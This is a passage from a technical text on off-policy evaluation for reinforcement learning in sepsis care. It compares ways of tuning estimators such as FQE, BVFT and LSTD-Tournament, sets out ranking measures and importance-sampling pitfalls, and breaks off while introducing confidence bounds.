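The optimistic function has the lower TD error, although it overestimates the policy's value by 40 points. More records would not change this result. Poor overlap is not the cause, because every patient in the example received the target policy's treatment. Removing the variance term from the TD error generally requires two independent outcomes of the same action in the same situation, a requirement known as the double-sampling problem. An analyst can get both outcomes by running a simulator twice from the same point, but patient records contain only one outcome for each treatment given.

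Knowing the exact Bellman error would solve only part of the problem. Miyaguchi proves an identity for FQE that connects it to the error in the policy's value:

estimated value − true value = Σₕ γʰ⁻¹ E_π[Bellman error at step h]

E_π averages over the situations and actions that the target policy would produce, while a validation score averages over those in the records. Suppose that 1% of recorded steps involve critical patients whom doctors left untreated, and that a candidate overestimates the value there by 80 and is exact elsewhere. Its root mean squared Bellman error is only 8. If the target policy brings half of its patients into that situation, the candidate overestimates the policy's value by 40 before discounting. Small errors can also add up, so that an overestimate of 2 points at each of 13 decisions becomes 26 points. Errors in opposite directions may cancel, leaving a good estimate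 with a poor Bellman score.

Zhang and Jiang found that the squared TD error ranked candidates poorly in two control tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a pendulum. They had expected it to rank them well because actions in these tasks have fully predictable results, which makes the variance term zero. The ranking was also poor in a version of a simulated taxi task where they could compute the Bellman error exactly.

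### Testing candidates for consistency

Several methods avoid the double-sampling problem by averaging over many patients before they measure the error. Batch value-function tournament (BVFT), which Zhang and Jiang turned from a theoretical proposal into a practical method, uses the candidates themselves to decide which patients to average over. To score a candidate Qᵢ for a given target policy, it proceeds as follows:

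1. Pair Qᵢ with another candidate Qⱼ and round the predictions of both.
2. Put two recorded steps in the same group if Qᵢ gives them the same rounded value and Qⱼ does too.
3. Average r + γ Qᵢ(s′, π(s′)) within each group, and compute the root mean squared difference between Qᵢ and these averages.
4. Repeat this for every Qⱼ and keep the largest difference as the score.

The method selects the candidate with the lowest score. In the example above, all the critical patients fall into one group with an average outcome of −80, which shows that the prediction of 0 is too optimistic.

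The rounding is also a setting. Rounding too coarsely puts different patients in the same group, while rounding too finely leaves one record in each group and turns the score back into the TD error. Both extremes tend to raise the score, so Zhang and Jiang choose the rounding that gives the lowest score. Their theorem on policy evaluation does not cover this rule, because the theorem requires the rounding to be set from a measure of overlap that is unknown in practice. The theorem also assumes varied records and a candidate close to the true Q. The number of records it requires grows as 1/ε⁴ for a permitted error of ε, so halving the error takes 16 times as many records.

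On five Atari video games, BVFT ranked policies about as well with 50,000 recorded steps as FQE did with a million. It did badly at first on three simulated-robot tasks, where the value functions that came with the policies were poor and no method without settings consistently beat random ranking. Zhang and Jiang then ran FQE with several settings on every policy and used BVFT to choose among the results. In all three tasks, the chosen estimates were more accurate than those from the best single setting. This is direct evidence that records can help tune FQE, but FQE learned from a million steps, about four times as many as the whole sepsis cohort provides.

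Miyaguchi's regret minimisation applies only to FQE and similar methods. It runs FQE with one candidate setting and, in each round, gives the same regression targets to all the other settings. It then measures every setting's squared error on held-back records and subtracts the smallest error from the candidate's. The noise in the targets affects both errors equally and cancels on average. The candidate's score is a discounted sum of the square roots of these differences. The method has no settings of its own, but it assumes that the records meet the minimum condition for overlap, and it compares each regression only with the other available ones.

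Its error guarantee is weak for realistic amounts of data. One part of the bound reflects how inaccurate the best available setting is, and a second part shrinks with the fourth root of the number of records. Over 30 undiscounted steps with rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can have a value above 30. If the unspecified constants in the theory equal 1, the second part is at least 190 with 480 records, and reducing it to 3 would take about 8 billion records. The bound helps show what makes the problem hard, but it is too loose to assure a hospital that the chosen setting is accurate.

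Miyaguchi also proposed kernel loss minimisation, which multiplies the TD errors of different recorded steps and gives more weight to similar pairs. Noise in separate steps is independent, so it largely averages out, but the analyst has to choose a measure of similarity. In a simulated inventory problem with 480 records from a random policy, Miyaguchi used kernel loss minimisation and regret minimisation to choose among eight versions of FQE, with between 1 and 128 regression trees. Regret minimisation did better than kernel loss minimisation with most of the six similarity measures, especially over longer episodes and for target policies that differed more from the random one. Miyaguchi describes this as a toy example.

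Liu and colleagues' LSTD-Tournament (from "least-squares temporal difference") avoids squaring the TD errors at all. It scores a candidate Qᵢ by

max over k of | (1/n) Σ Qₖ(s, a) × [Qᵢ(s, a) − r − γ Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))] |

The test averages the term in brackets, the TD error, using each candidate Qₖ in turn as the weights. If Qᵢ is the true function, all these averages are close to zero. In the example, weighting by the true function gives critical patients a weight of −80, and the optimistic function's score rises to 1,600. Weighting by the optimistic function gives critical patients a weight of zero, so its error disappears from the average. If every candidate gave critical patients a value of zero, all of them would pass this part of the test.

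The guarantee for LSTD-Tournament assumes that the true Q is among the candidates. It also requires that a matrix built from each wrong candidate and the true Q be safely invertible, which depends partly on overlap. Under these conditions, halving the error takes four times as many records, compared with 16 times as many for BVFT. Van der Laan and colleagues point out that the guarantee can weaken when candidates are nearly identical, as they may be when they come from similar settings.

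Sometimes the candidates are whole simulators rather than functions. A common check compares each simulator's predicted next situations with the recorded ones, but the result depends on the units of measurement and is biased when patients respond unpredictably. Liu and colleagues proposed a regression-based alternative. For each simulator i, they compute what its Q would predict if the next step followed each simulator j in turn. The version that best fits the recorded targets estimates the right side of the Bellman equation, and simulator i's score is its mean squared distance from that estimate. Another of their selectors uses the same predictions to choose the sign of each TD error, so that positive and negative errors do not cancel. Both selectors assume that one of the simulators is correct.

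### Experiments with known answers

Liu and colleagues also designed a test protocol that lets the experimenter control the quality of the candidates. They made 15 versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with different gravity and another 15 with different amounts of random noise. One version serves as the real environment and produces 3,200 recorded steps. They compute a candidate Q from each version by running the target policy in it 128 times from each required starting point. This avoids training FQE, and the true value of every target policy is available for comparison.

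LSTD-Tournament was the most dependable method across the different versions of the real world. Some other methods occasionally beat it but failed badly elsewhere. BVFT mostly made the same choices as squared TD error, possibly because 3,200 steps were too few to form useful groups. Unexpectedly, LSTD-Tournament generally did better than the selectors that had access to the simulators. Selection was hardest when the candidates differed moderately, since nearly identical candidates give nearly the same answer and very different ones are easy to tell apart. Errors grew as the candidates moved away from the truth, and for most methods they also grew as fewer records came from the target policy.

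Van der Laan and colleagues later ran the same tests with a new method, pairwise Bellman validation, which weights the TD errors by the difference between two candidates. The ideal weights would be the candidate's own error, Qᵢ − Q, and subtracting another candidate that is close to Q gives nearly the same result. A penalty limits the influence of poor comparisons. The method's guarantee holds even if no candidate is exactly right, but the unweighted version requires a condition linking the records to the target policy's behaviour, which can fail when the target policy differs from the one that produced the records.

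The table gives the average absolute error in the policy's estimated value after selection. The last column covers 220 combinations of robot task, data quality and target policy from the DeepOPE benchmark, with 60 versions of FQE to choose from in each. It gives the error as a share of the gap between the best and worst reference policies.

| Selection method | Hopper, main tests | Hopper, poor overlap | Hopper, five simulators | DeepOPE |
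|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 2.56 | 0.73 |
| LSTD-Tournament, basic form | 2.46 | 6.50 | 1.89 | 0.59 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalised form | 3.09 | 8.04 | 1.36 | 0.60 |
| Pairwise Bellman validation | 1.78 | 5.26 | 1.25 | 0.60 |

All the newer methods beat squared TD error, but poor overlap more than doubled their errors on Hopper. The DeepOPE results are less encouraging, with an average error of about 60% of the range, which could make a middling policy look like the best one. These averages do not show whether the methods selected poorly among the 60 versions of FQE or all 60 were poor.

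In separate Hopper tests, a version of pairwise Bellman validation that reweights the records towards the target policy had the lowest average error. About one in ten of the recorded episodes in those tests followed the target policy throughout. A hospital would seldom have such a large share of matching records, and in the three-decision example the share is one in a thousand.

### Testing one estimate against another

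Cross-validation, the standard way to tune models in machine learning, needs a known answer for the held-back data. Cief and colleagues use an unbiased estimate in its place, from importance sampling or the doubly robust estimator, which they call the validator. Their method is for problems with a single decision, and it has four steps:

1. Split the records at random, giving more of them to whichever of the candidate estimator and the validator has the higher variance.
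2. Apply the candidate estimator to one part and the validator to the other, and square the difference between the results.
3. Repeat this for ten splits, average the squared differences and add a margin for how much they vary.
4. Choose the estimator with the lowest total and apply it to all the records.

The tests used nine classification data sets, recast as decision problems in which an action is a guess at the right category and a correct guess earns 1. Seven estimators were tuned under 90 combinations of data set, behaviour policy and target policy. Cross-validation often matched the tuning rules recommended by the estimators' inventors, and it also worked where no such rule existed. When cross-validation was used to choose both the estimator and its settings, its mean squared error was about a tenth of that of PAS-IF, a rival method. The doubly robust validator chose well even when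 the doubly robust estimator was not the best choice for the final estimate.

The validator must be unbiased, as Cief and colleagues stress, because a biased one favours estimators with a similar bias. It also needs enough matching records. In the 37% of three-decision data sets that contain no match, importance sampling returns 0 for every split. Cross-validation would then favour whichever estimator came closest to 0 and would reject an FQE estimate of 60, even if 60 were correct. More random splits cannot help, because they reuse the same patients.

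A different check is possible when the records come from several policies. *Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Policy Evaluation* (Saito et al., 2021) presents a procedure for measuring how much an estimator's accuracy varies with its settings and with the target policy. Saito and colleagues applied it to an online platform that had used three policies with known action probabilities. They took each policy in turn as the target, estimated its value from the records of the other two, and compared the estimate with the value in the target's own records. They repeated this with 1,000 random seeds, drawing the settings of the reward-prediction model at random and using a tuning rule to choose thresholds such as the clipping limit. This produces a set of squared errors for each of the seven estimators, from which the data scientists can see whether an estimator is accurate only when the settings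 suit it.

Cief and colleagues object that this finds the best estimator for a policy that someone has already used, not for the new one. The objection is serious because Voloshin and colleagues found that an estimator's accuracy varies greatly between target policies. A hospital that had changed its sepsis protocol could test its estimators on that change, but doctors would have followed both protocols, and a learned policy that withholds treatment from the sickest patients would be much harder to evaluate.

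### Whether the circle disappears

This circularity nearly disappears in a randomised trial with a single treatment decision, because the behaviour probabilities are known, so importance sampling is unbiased and can be used as the validator. Its variance is manageable if the trial often assigned the treatments that the target policy would choose. With ordinary hospital records, the behaviour probabilities have to be estimated by a model that has its own settings to choose, so the circularity returns.

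BVFT, LSTD-Tournament, pairwise Bellman validation and the simulator-based selectors shift the circularity to the choice of candidates. Someone still has to decide which networks, training lengths or simulators to include, and a low score does not prove that any of them is close to the truth. In theory, adding candidates does little harm, because the guarantees weaken only with the logarithm of their number. But 60 networks trained on the same records may all make the same mistake about critical patients, whom doctors almost never left untreated. Regret minimisation has the same weakness, because it can only find the best of the regressions it compares. Saito and colleagues' procedure relies instead on the new policy being similar to old ones.

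A confidence bound usually treats the estimator's settings as fixed, so the choice of settings affects the deployment argument. Suppose the estimate of 45 that passed earlier, with a lower bound of 33.5 against the doctors' 30, came from FQE with one network size. If another reasonable network size gives 38 with the same standard error, the bound is 26.5 and the policy fails. Neither standard error includes the difference between the networks, and an analyst who wants the policy to pass can keep the one that gives 45. A hospital can reduce this risk by deciding, before it sees any estimates, how it will choose the settings, and by reporting the bound for every setting it considered reasonable.

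## Ranking candidate policies

Once a hospital has chosen an estimator, it can use it to rank the candidate policies. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats estimating a policy's value and selecting the best policy as separate objectives. For example, Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained 96 policies on a sepsis simulator where survival earned +1 and death −1. A model fitted to the records scored almost every policy near 0, which was consistently too low, but the order of the scores still matched the true order fairly well.

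### Rank correlation and regret

Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings of the same candidates. Number the n candidates from best to worst by their estimates, then again by their true values, and let dᵢ be the difference between candidate i's two numbers. If there are no ties,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 when the two orders agree, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average when the ranking is random.

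Regret@k measures the value lost by looking only at the top of the ranking:

regret@k = value of the best candidate − value of the best among the k with the highest estimates

Suppose a hospital has five candidates and two estimators:

| Candidate | True value | First estimator | Second estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 85 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 80 | 45 |
| C | 35 | 75 | 40 |
| D | 30 | 70 | 35 |
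| E | −20 | 20 | 60 |

The first estimator overestimates every candidate by 40 points, but its rank correlation is 1 and its regret@1 is 0. The second has a slightly smaller RMSE, 36 against 40, and is off by only 5 points for four of the five candidates. However, it ranks the harmful policy E first, so its rank correlation is 0 and its regret@1 is 65.

Rank correlation is much less sensitive to this mistake when there are many candidates. If an estimator puts the worst of n policies first and orders the others correctly, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6/(n + 1). That is 0.45 with ten candidates and 0.94 with 96, although the hospital would choose the worst policy both times. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) notes that the measure can mislead when used for selecting a policy. Spearman's correlation is still a standard measure, and *STITCH-OPE* (2025) reports it with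 regret@1 for sets of ten policies.

Regret is easier to interpret because it is in units of value, but many papers rescale it. *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (2021) divides it by the gap between the best and worst candidates, so that it lies between 0 and 1. Choosing D instead of A then gives a regret of 15/65 = 0.23. Without E, the same choice would give 15/15 = 1. Including a few terrible policies can therefore make a selection method look better.

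For k above 1, regret@k assumes that someone can try all k policies in practice and keep the best. The second estimator has a regret@2 of 0 only because the hospital would try both E and A. E would harm the patients in its trial. A trial of five policies would need 13,500 patients, at the 2,700 per policy calculated earlier. For a hospital that can't run such trials, only regret@1 describes the loss.

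*Active Offline Policy Selection* (2021) used simulations to measure how often selection procedures run the worst candidate policies. A procedure that divided its trials evenly used 10.5% to 12% of them on the worst tenth of the candidates. The paper's method, which chooses the next policy to run as results come in, reduced this to between 0.17% and 1.4%, but it still has to run policies that nobody has shown to be safe.

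### Policies that stay close to the records

The most favourable evidence for ranking with FQE comes from *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues trained 256 policies for each of several simulated control tasks, including moving blocks with a robot arm and steering a humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom through a corridor using only images from its own viewpoint.

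The policies came from three algorithms. Behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, produced 64. Critic regularized regression (CRR) produced 128; it also imitates the recorded actions but prefers those with high estimated values. D4PG produced 64; it chooses the actions with the highest values under its own value function, and nothing keeps it near the behaviour policy. Within each algorithm, the policies differed in network size, learning rate and training length.

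Paine and colleagues measured each policy's true value by running it for 100 episodes. They compared this with the value function learned during training and with a new estimate from FQE. The learned value functions were too optimistic on every task, most of all for D4PG. On the humanoid tasks, ranking by these value functions put D4PG's policies first, although they were actually the worst.

FQE greatly reduced the overestimation. For behaviour cloning and CRR, its rank correlations with the true values were above 0.9 on most tasks, and regret@5 was often close to zero. For D4PG on the humanoid tasks, FQE still overestimated severely and the rank correlation was low. The correlation was also low when policies from all three algorithms were ranked together. A hospital that ranked cautious and unconstrained policies together would have the same problem, because the policies with the most inflated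 estimates could rank highest.

Paine and colleagues compare regret@5 with the regret of the median policy, which is a weak baseline. The median policy would rank about 128th of 256, but the best of five policies drawn at random ranks about 43rd on average, so even an estimator that ranked policies at random would usually beat the median. A regret close to zero is still a good result, and the high rank correlations do not depend on this comparison.

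Paine and colleagues did little to test FQE's own settings. They took them from an existing CRR program and used the same ones for every task. They varied only the number of training steps, and only on the simpler control tasks. This made little difference, although the estimates for D4PG eventually diverged on one task. They describe choosing FQE's settings as an open problem. They also did not examine how many records a reliable ranking needs or how the choice of behaviour policy affects it.

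Tang and Wiens found similar results with simulated sepsis patients. Each patient is described by diabetes status and four vital signs, and each decision is a combination of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. The validation set contained 10,000 patients, and the table gives the average rank correlation over ten repetitions.

| Basis for ranking the 96 policies | Rank correlation |
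|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Model-based estimation | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust, with FQE predictions | 0.64 |
| TD error, or the learning algorithm's own value estimates | below 0.3 |

The doubly robust estimator ranked the policies less well than either method it combines, and its regret@1 sometimes exceeded 0.5. Without discounting, a regret of 0.5 means survival is 25 percentage points lower. All the OPE methods had almost no regret@5, so their top five usually included the best policy or one nearly as good.

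This suggests using OPE to shorten the list before a more careful comparison. Tang and Wiens used weighted importance sampling, which requires little computation, to keep 24 of the 96 policies and then ranked those with FQE. The regret was at least as low as with FQE alone, and the process took much less computing time.

Two features of the experiment made ranking easier than it would be in a hospital. The behaviour policy chose all eight treatment combinations with equal probability, so the records contained many examples of each. The candidates also varied widely in quality, because some had only one or two rounds of training. A policy trained for one round reflects only the immediate reward, which in this simulator is zero until the patient dies or leaves hospital.

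### Two games that defeat the ranking

*When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, which Vincent Liu, Nagarajan, Patterson and White presented at the AAMAS conference in 2026, gives a much less favourable picture. They trained policies for the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest with CQL, varying the training length and the strength of the penalty that keeps CQL's value estimates low. The paper reports 90 policies, although the settings it lists for these games, three penalties and 20 training lengths, would give 60. They used a million steps recorded while another program learned to play, half for training and half for selection.

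FQE did not rank the policies effectively in either game, and a plot of its estimates against the true scores shows no clear relationship. Vincent Liu and colleagues then split each game's policies into those from the first and second halves of training and used FQE to pick the best policy in each group. Over five sets of records, FQE did not consistently beat choosing at random, and its results varied greatly between sets. The data sets were standard, public and not designed to be difficult.

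FQE also worked well for them under other conditions. They ranked 90 CQL policies in two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and swinging a jointed arm, using records made by running a mixture of all the candidates. With about 1,000 episodes, FQE's regret was small. When it went wrong, it had usually overestimated one candidate by a large amount. They had already removed the worst overestimates by rejecting any policy whose FQE estimate was far above the highest possible return.

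### What could explain the difference

Neither study tuned FQE extensively, so tuning is unlikely to be the main reason their results differ. The learning algorithms are a more likely reason. The high correlations in the study by Paine and colleagues came from algorithms that imitate the records. CQL discourages unfamiliar actions less directly, and FQE often diverged on CQL's policies in the robot tests described earlier. Even Paine and colleagues found poor rankings for D4PG's policies on the humanoid tasks.

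Overlap probably matters too. In the control tasks, every candidate had contributed to the records, while the Atari records came from a program that was not designed to reproduce the candidates' behaviour. Vincent Liu and colleagues say this may be a weakness of the Atari data. Games with image inputs are also harder than balancing a pole, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of overlap.

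The range of quality among the candidates affects the result even if the estimator is equally accurate. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true values, and suppose the estimation errors are independent of those values and have a standard deviation of 10. The ordinary correlation between estimates and true values is then

s / √(s² + 10²)

This is 0.95 for s = 30 and 0.45 for s = 5. Paine and colleagues varied the learning rate by a factor of 100 and the network width by a factor of 16, which would tend to produce both good and bad policies. The Atari candidates differed only in penalty and training length, and the test of choosing the best one used only half of the training range at a time.

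Benchmark designers often want candidate policies whose values vary widely. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) creates this variation by adding different amounts of random noise to the candidates' actions. A wide range is useful for testing whether a method can screen out bad policies, but a hospital that has already discarded its bad policies has to compare the remaining ones, whose values may be much closer together.

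The two studies also measured regret differently. One reports its main results for k = 5, and the other reports its Atari results for k = 1, which is more demanding. Because the studies did not change these factors one at a time, it is hard to say how much each contributes. A hospital can improve its chances by considering only policies that stay close to its doctors' practice. However, such policies have less room to improve on that practice, and in the EpiCare simulator the ones with the most accurate estimates did worse than the standard of care.

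### Why choosing can be as hard as estimating

Vincent Liu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, choosing the better of two policies takes no fewer records than estimating how good each one is. They do this by showing how to turn any method for choosing between policies, here called a selector, into a method for estimating a policy's value.

Suppose an analyst has a reliable selector and wants to find the survival rate under a target policy:

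1. Add an imaginary first decision to the problem. One option ends the episode at once with a fixed reward r, and the other begins the patient's normal care.
2. Offer the selector two policies. The first takes the fixed reward, so its value is r. The second begins normal care and then follows the target policy, so its value is the unknown survival rate.
3. If the selector chooses the fixed reward, the survival rate is at most r, within the selector's margin of error. If it chooses the target policy, the survival rate is at least r, within the same margin.
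4. Set r to the middle of the remaining range and ask again.

If the target policy's true survival rate is 60% and the analyst starts with r = 50%, the selector chooses the target policy. With r = 75%, it chooses the fixed reward, so the survival rate is between 50% and 75%. After seven comparisons, this range is less than one percentage point wide. The analyst invented the first decision and knows its results, so adding records of it requires no more patient data. The selector therefore can't need far fewer patient records than evaluation does, because this procedure would then evaluate the policy with fewer records than evaluation requires.

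The full proof also accounts for the selector's mistakes. If there are m questions and the final estimate may fail with probability at most δ, each answer may fail with probability at most δ/m. Because m grows only with the logarithm of the required precision, the overhead is small.

Conversely, any method for evaluating policies can be used to select one. If every estimate is within ε/2 of the policy's true value, the policy with the highest estimate has a true value within ε of the best candidate's. This also requires only slightly more data as the number of candidates grows.

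The imaginary problem resembles the hospital's choice between deploying a new policy and keeping current practice, whose value the records show fairly directly. Each question in the proof is whether the target policy beats a known standard, so having only two candidates does not make the comparison easy. The theorem does allow easy cases, such as when all candidates have the same value. Any choice is then correct, even if nobody can estimate that value.

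The paper also derives a minimum number of records for the worst case. With A possible actions, H decisions and a permitted loss of ε, where returns lie between 0 and 1, any reliable selector needs at least about

A^(H−1) / ε²

episodes, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. To see why, imagine a sequence of situations in which only one action leads onwards and every other action leads to a dead end with no reward. At each step, the action that leads onwards is the one that the behaviour policy chooses least often, so its probability is at most 1/A. The target policy always takes it. Now consider two versions of this world that differ only in how often the final step brings a reward. Only a record that follows the whole sequence can help tell them apart, and at most one record in A^H does so.

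For the sepsis problem, with 25 actions and 13 decisions, A^(H−1) is about 6 × 10¹⁶. The bound applies when nothing learned about one situation helps with another, so a hospital does not necessarily need that many patients. FQE can work with far fewer records if similar patients respond similarly and the records overlap with every candidate policy. The hospital needs good reasons to make these assumptions, because no selection method can avoid the bound without them.

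### Selecting by Bellman error

Vincent Liu and colleagues propose identifiable Bellman error selection (IBES) as an alternative to ranking policies by their estimated values. It applies to algorithms that learn a value function q and then take the action with the highest value. IBES looks for the function that comes closest to satisfying the Bellman equation for the best possible policy. For each recorded step, it computes the TD error

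δ = r + max over a′ of q(s′, a′) − q(s, a)

As explained earlier, squaring δ directly would also count the random variation in patients' responses. IBES instead fits a regression g(s, a) that predicts δ, then scores the candidate by

(1/n) Σ [2 g(s, a) δ − g(s, a)²]

If g equals the average δ for each situation and action, this score equals the mean squared Bellman error. In the earlier example of stable and critical patients, the optimistic function gave critical patients a value of 0 when the true value was −80. Their δ is +100 or −100 and averages −80, so their score is 2 × 6,400 − 6,400 = 6,400. They are half of all patients, so the overall score is 3,200, as before. The true function scores 0.

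Unlike with FQE, the analyst can choose the settings of g by ordinary validation. The regression predicts δ, which the analyst can compute for every held-out record, so it is sensible to choose the network with the lowest prediction error on those records. This removes part of the circularity in choosing an estimator's settings.

In exchange, IBES makes stronger assumptions. The records must overlap with an optimal policy as well as with every candidate, and at least one candidate function must nearly satisfy the Bellman equation. The guarantee limits the loss in value to

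2H √(C (ε_sub + ε_est))

where C measures how poorly the records cover these policies, ε_sub is the smallest mean squared Bellman error among the candidates and ε_est is the error in estimating it. More records reduce ε_est but not ε_sub. With 13 decisions, C = 10 and a total error of 0.0001 on returns between 0 and 1, the permitted loss is 0.82. The guarantee then excludes hardly any policy.

Bellman error measures the value function more than the policy it produces. If the optimal value function is multiplied by 100, its Bellman error becomes very large, but the same actions still have the highest values, so the policy is still optimal. IBES would rank that function below a slightly inaccurate one that leads to a worse policy.

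In the control tasks, IBES needed fewer records than BVFT and other methods based on Bellman error, and with small samples it often did better than FQE. Using FQE to pick ten candidates and IBES to choose among them gave the most consistent results. On the Atari games, however, IBES did not consistently beat random choice either. In Breakout, when no candidate was close to optimal, it tended to choose functions with little training, which have small errors because they predict small values everywhere. Sepsis records could cause a similar problem because the reward comes only at the end of the stay. Without discounting, a function that predicts the same value for every patient satisfies the Bellman equation at every decision except the last.

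### How importance sampling can prefer the worse policy

Importance sampling gives unbiased estimates of a policy's value when the behaviour probabilities are known, but the policy with the highest estimate can still be the wrong choice most of the time. Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, call a selection method unfair if it chooses a worse policy more often than the best one.

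The three-decision example shows how this happens. The hospital again has 1,000 records, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching the target policy at all three decisions. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, a policy's value is its survival rate. Suppose that rate is 60% for the target policy and 50% for the clinicians. The hospital can estimate the clinicians' rate to within a few percentage points by averaging the recorded outcomes.

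The estimate for the target policy is zero unless at least one matching patient survived. Each record has a probability of 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.0006 of being both a match and a survivor, so the probability that none of them is

(1 − 0.0006)^1000 ≈ 0.55

In 55% of data sets, therefore, the better policy has an estimated survival rate of zero, so the hospital keeps the clinicians' policy. In the other 45%, the estimate is 100% or more. The table compares these results with those for a policy worse than the clinicians'.

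| True survival rate | Estimate is 0% | Estimate is 100% | Estimate is 200% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% of data sets | 33% | 12% |
| 40% | 67% of data sets | 27% | 6% |

The hospital would adopt the better policy in 45% of data sets and the worse one in 33%, so the records hardly help it tell the two apart. These rates also depend on how outcomes are scored. If death counted as −100 and survival as +100, the clinicians' value would be 0, the same as the estimate when there are no matches. The hospital would then adopt the better policy in about 57% of data sets, even with the same patients.

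In this example the clinicians' policy has an advantage because its estimate is much more precise. Doroudi and colleagues show that selection can go wrong even between two policies equally far from the behaviour policy. In their simulated task, an agent moves along a chain of ten positions for 200 steps. Going left returns it to the start and earns 1 point, while going right earns nothing until the agent reaches the far end, where each further step right earns 10 points. The behaviour policy chooses left and right equally often.

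One target policy goes left 99% of the time and would earn about 200 points. The other goes right 99% of the time and would earn more than 1,700. With 1,000 recorded episodes, ordinary importance sampling gives the left-going policy the higher estimate about 60% of the time, and weighted importance sampling does so about 95% of the time. The episodes rarely contain the long run of steps to the right that leads to the large rewards. Weighted importance sampling usually has a lower mean squared error, but it picks the worse policy more often in this example.

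Importance sampling can also favour policies that do well in short episodes. The weight of a long episode is the product of more ratios, most of which may be below 1, so it is typically tiny. In a second example from Doroudi and colleagues, half of the episodes last 2 steps and half last 80. One policy earns points mainly in the short episodes and has a value of about 1.4, and its median importance-sampling estimate was 0.98. The other earns points mainly in the long episodes and has a value of about 40, but its median estimate was 0.01. Hospital stays also vary in length, and an estimate dominated by short stays would give little information about patients who need treatment for weeks.

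One remedy is to compute a separate weighted estimate for each episode length, then average across lengths. This corrected the choice in the second example when the longer episodes had 20 steps or more. In another test, where the policy affected how long episodes lasted, the method still ranked the worse policy higher in one condition.

Doroudi and colleagues also derive a condition that guarantees a fair choice between two policies. If returns cannot be negative, it is enough that

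w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ ≤ D √(2n / ln 2)

where w₁ and w₂ are the largest possible weights under the two policies, V₁ and V₂ the largest possible returns, D the difference between the policies' true values and n the number of records. In the three-decision example, the largest weights are 1,000 and 1, the largest return is 1 and the difference is 0.1. The condition then requires about 35 million records just to ensure that the better policy wins at least half the time. A direct calculation for this example shows that about 160,000 records would make it win 95% of the time. The general condition is too strict to be practical, as they acknowledge, but even the smaller number is eight times the size of the whole sepsis cohort.

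### Splitting the records more than once

Selection usually starts by dividing the records into one part for training the policies and another for evaluating them. With few records, this division can decide the result. If the patients who show the benefit of a good policy all end up in the training part, the evaluation cannot recognise that policy. If they all end up in the evaluation part, no algorithm can learn it. Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, in *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (2022), propose repeating the division:

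1. Divide the records at random into two equal parts.
2. Train a policy on the first part with every combination of algorithm and settings, and estimate its value on the second part.
3. Repeat this several times and average the estimates for each combination.
4. Choose the combination with the highest average and use it to train a final policy on all the records.

They prove that in some problems a single split has a substantial chance of choosing the wrong combination, while averaging over more and more splits leads to the right one. The proof uses a constructed example in which high rewards are rare, so it does not guarantee the same result for every data set. Repeated splitting also cannot add information about a kind of patient who is missing from all the records.

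Nie and colleagues tested the method on two versions of the sepsis simulator, using weighted importance sampling for the estimates. The version with 1,000 patients hides some patient information from the policy. The table gives the true average return of the final policy, where higher is better. The two columns' scales are not comparable.

| Selection method | 200 patients | 1,000 patients, some information hidden |
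|---|---|---|
| BVFT choosing among FQE estimates | −19.3 | −1.9 |
| Cross-validation in two parts | −10.3 | 0.7 |
| Cross-validation in five parts | −20.3 | −1.9 |
| Two random splits | −13.0 | 2.4 |
| Five random splits | −7.9 | 6.8 |
| Optimal policy | −1.9 | 7.9 |

Five random splits gave the best result in both versions. Five-part cross-validation did badly, probably because each evaluation part was too small. In the smaller data set, each part had only 40 patients. In the version with hidden information, using a single split to choose among as many as 540 combinations was almost the same as choosing at random. Repeated splitting helped less as the number of patients increased, but it still helped with 5,000.

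The method selects a way of training policies, then uses it to train the new policy that reaches patients. The averaged estimates are for earlier policies, and retraining can change a policy considerably, as the 26% agreement between Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis policies showed. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no accurate estimate of the final policy's value, because the last training step uses all the records. A hospital that wants to certify that policy has to set aside some records before the first split.

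## Confidence intervals and how often they are right

Even a perfect ranking doesn't show whether the top policy is better than current practice. To determine that, a hospital has to know how far its estimate of the policy's value could be from the true value. Steier argues that interval estimates make OPE a natural way to decide whether to deploy a policy.

A confidence interval is a range that contains the true value in a stated share of data sets, such as 95%, if the procedure behind it works as intended. A lower confidence bound is the one-sided version, which limits only how bad the policy could be. The candidate from earlier, with an estimate of 45 and a standard error of 7, has a two-sided 95% interval from 31.3 to 58.7, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The one-sided 95% bound is higher, at 33.5, because it allows the full 5% at the lower end.

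Coverage is the share of data sets for which the interval or bound holds. It is a property of the procedure, because any single interval either contains the true value or does not. If a nominal 95% lower bound has only 60% coverage, a policy slightly worse than current practice can pass as better than current practice almost 40% of the time.

An interval is valid if its coverage is at least as high as claimed, and useful if it is narrow enough to inform a decision. An interval of 0% to 100% for survival is valid but not useful. Some of the methods below produce intervals nearly that wide, while others produce narrow ones that miss the true value.

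### Bounds that hold for any distribution

The most reliable bounds assume very little about how outcomes vary. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas and colleagues first rescale returns so that the worst possible return is 0 and the best is 1. Let Xᵢ = WᵢGᵢ be the weighted return of record i, X̄ the average over n records and b the largest value that a weighted return could take. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's value V satisfies

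V ≥ X̄ − b √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For a 95% bound, δ is 0.05. The empirical Bernstein inequality also uses the sample variance s²:

V ≥ X̄ − √(2s² ln(2/δ) / n) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

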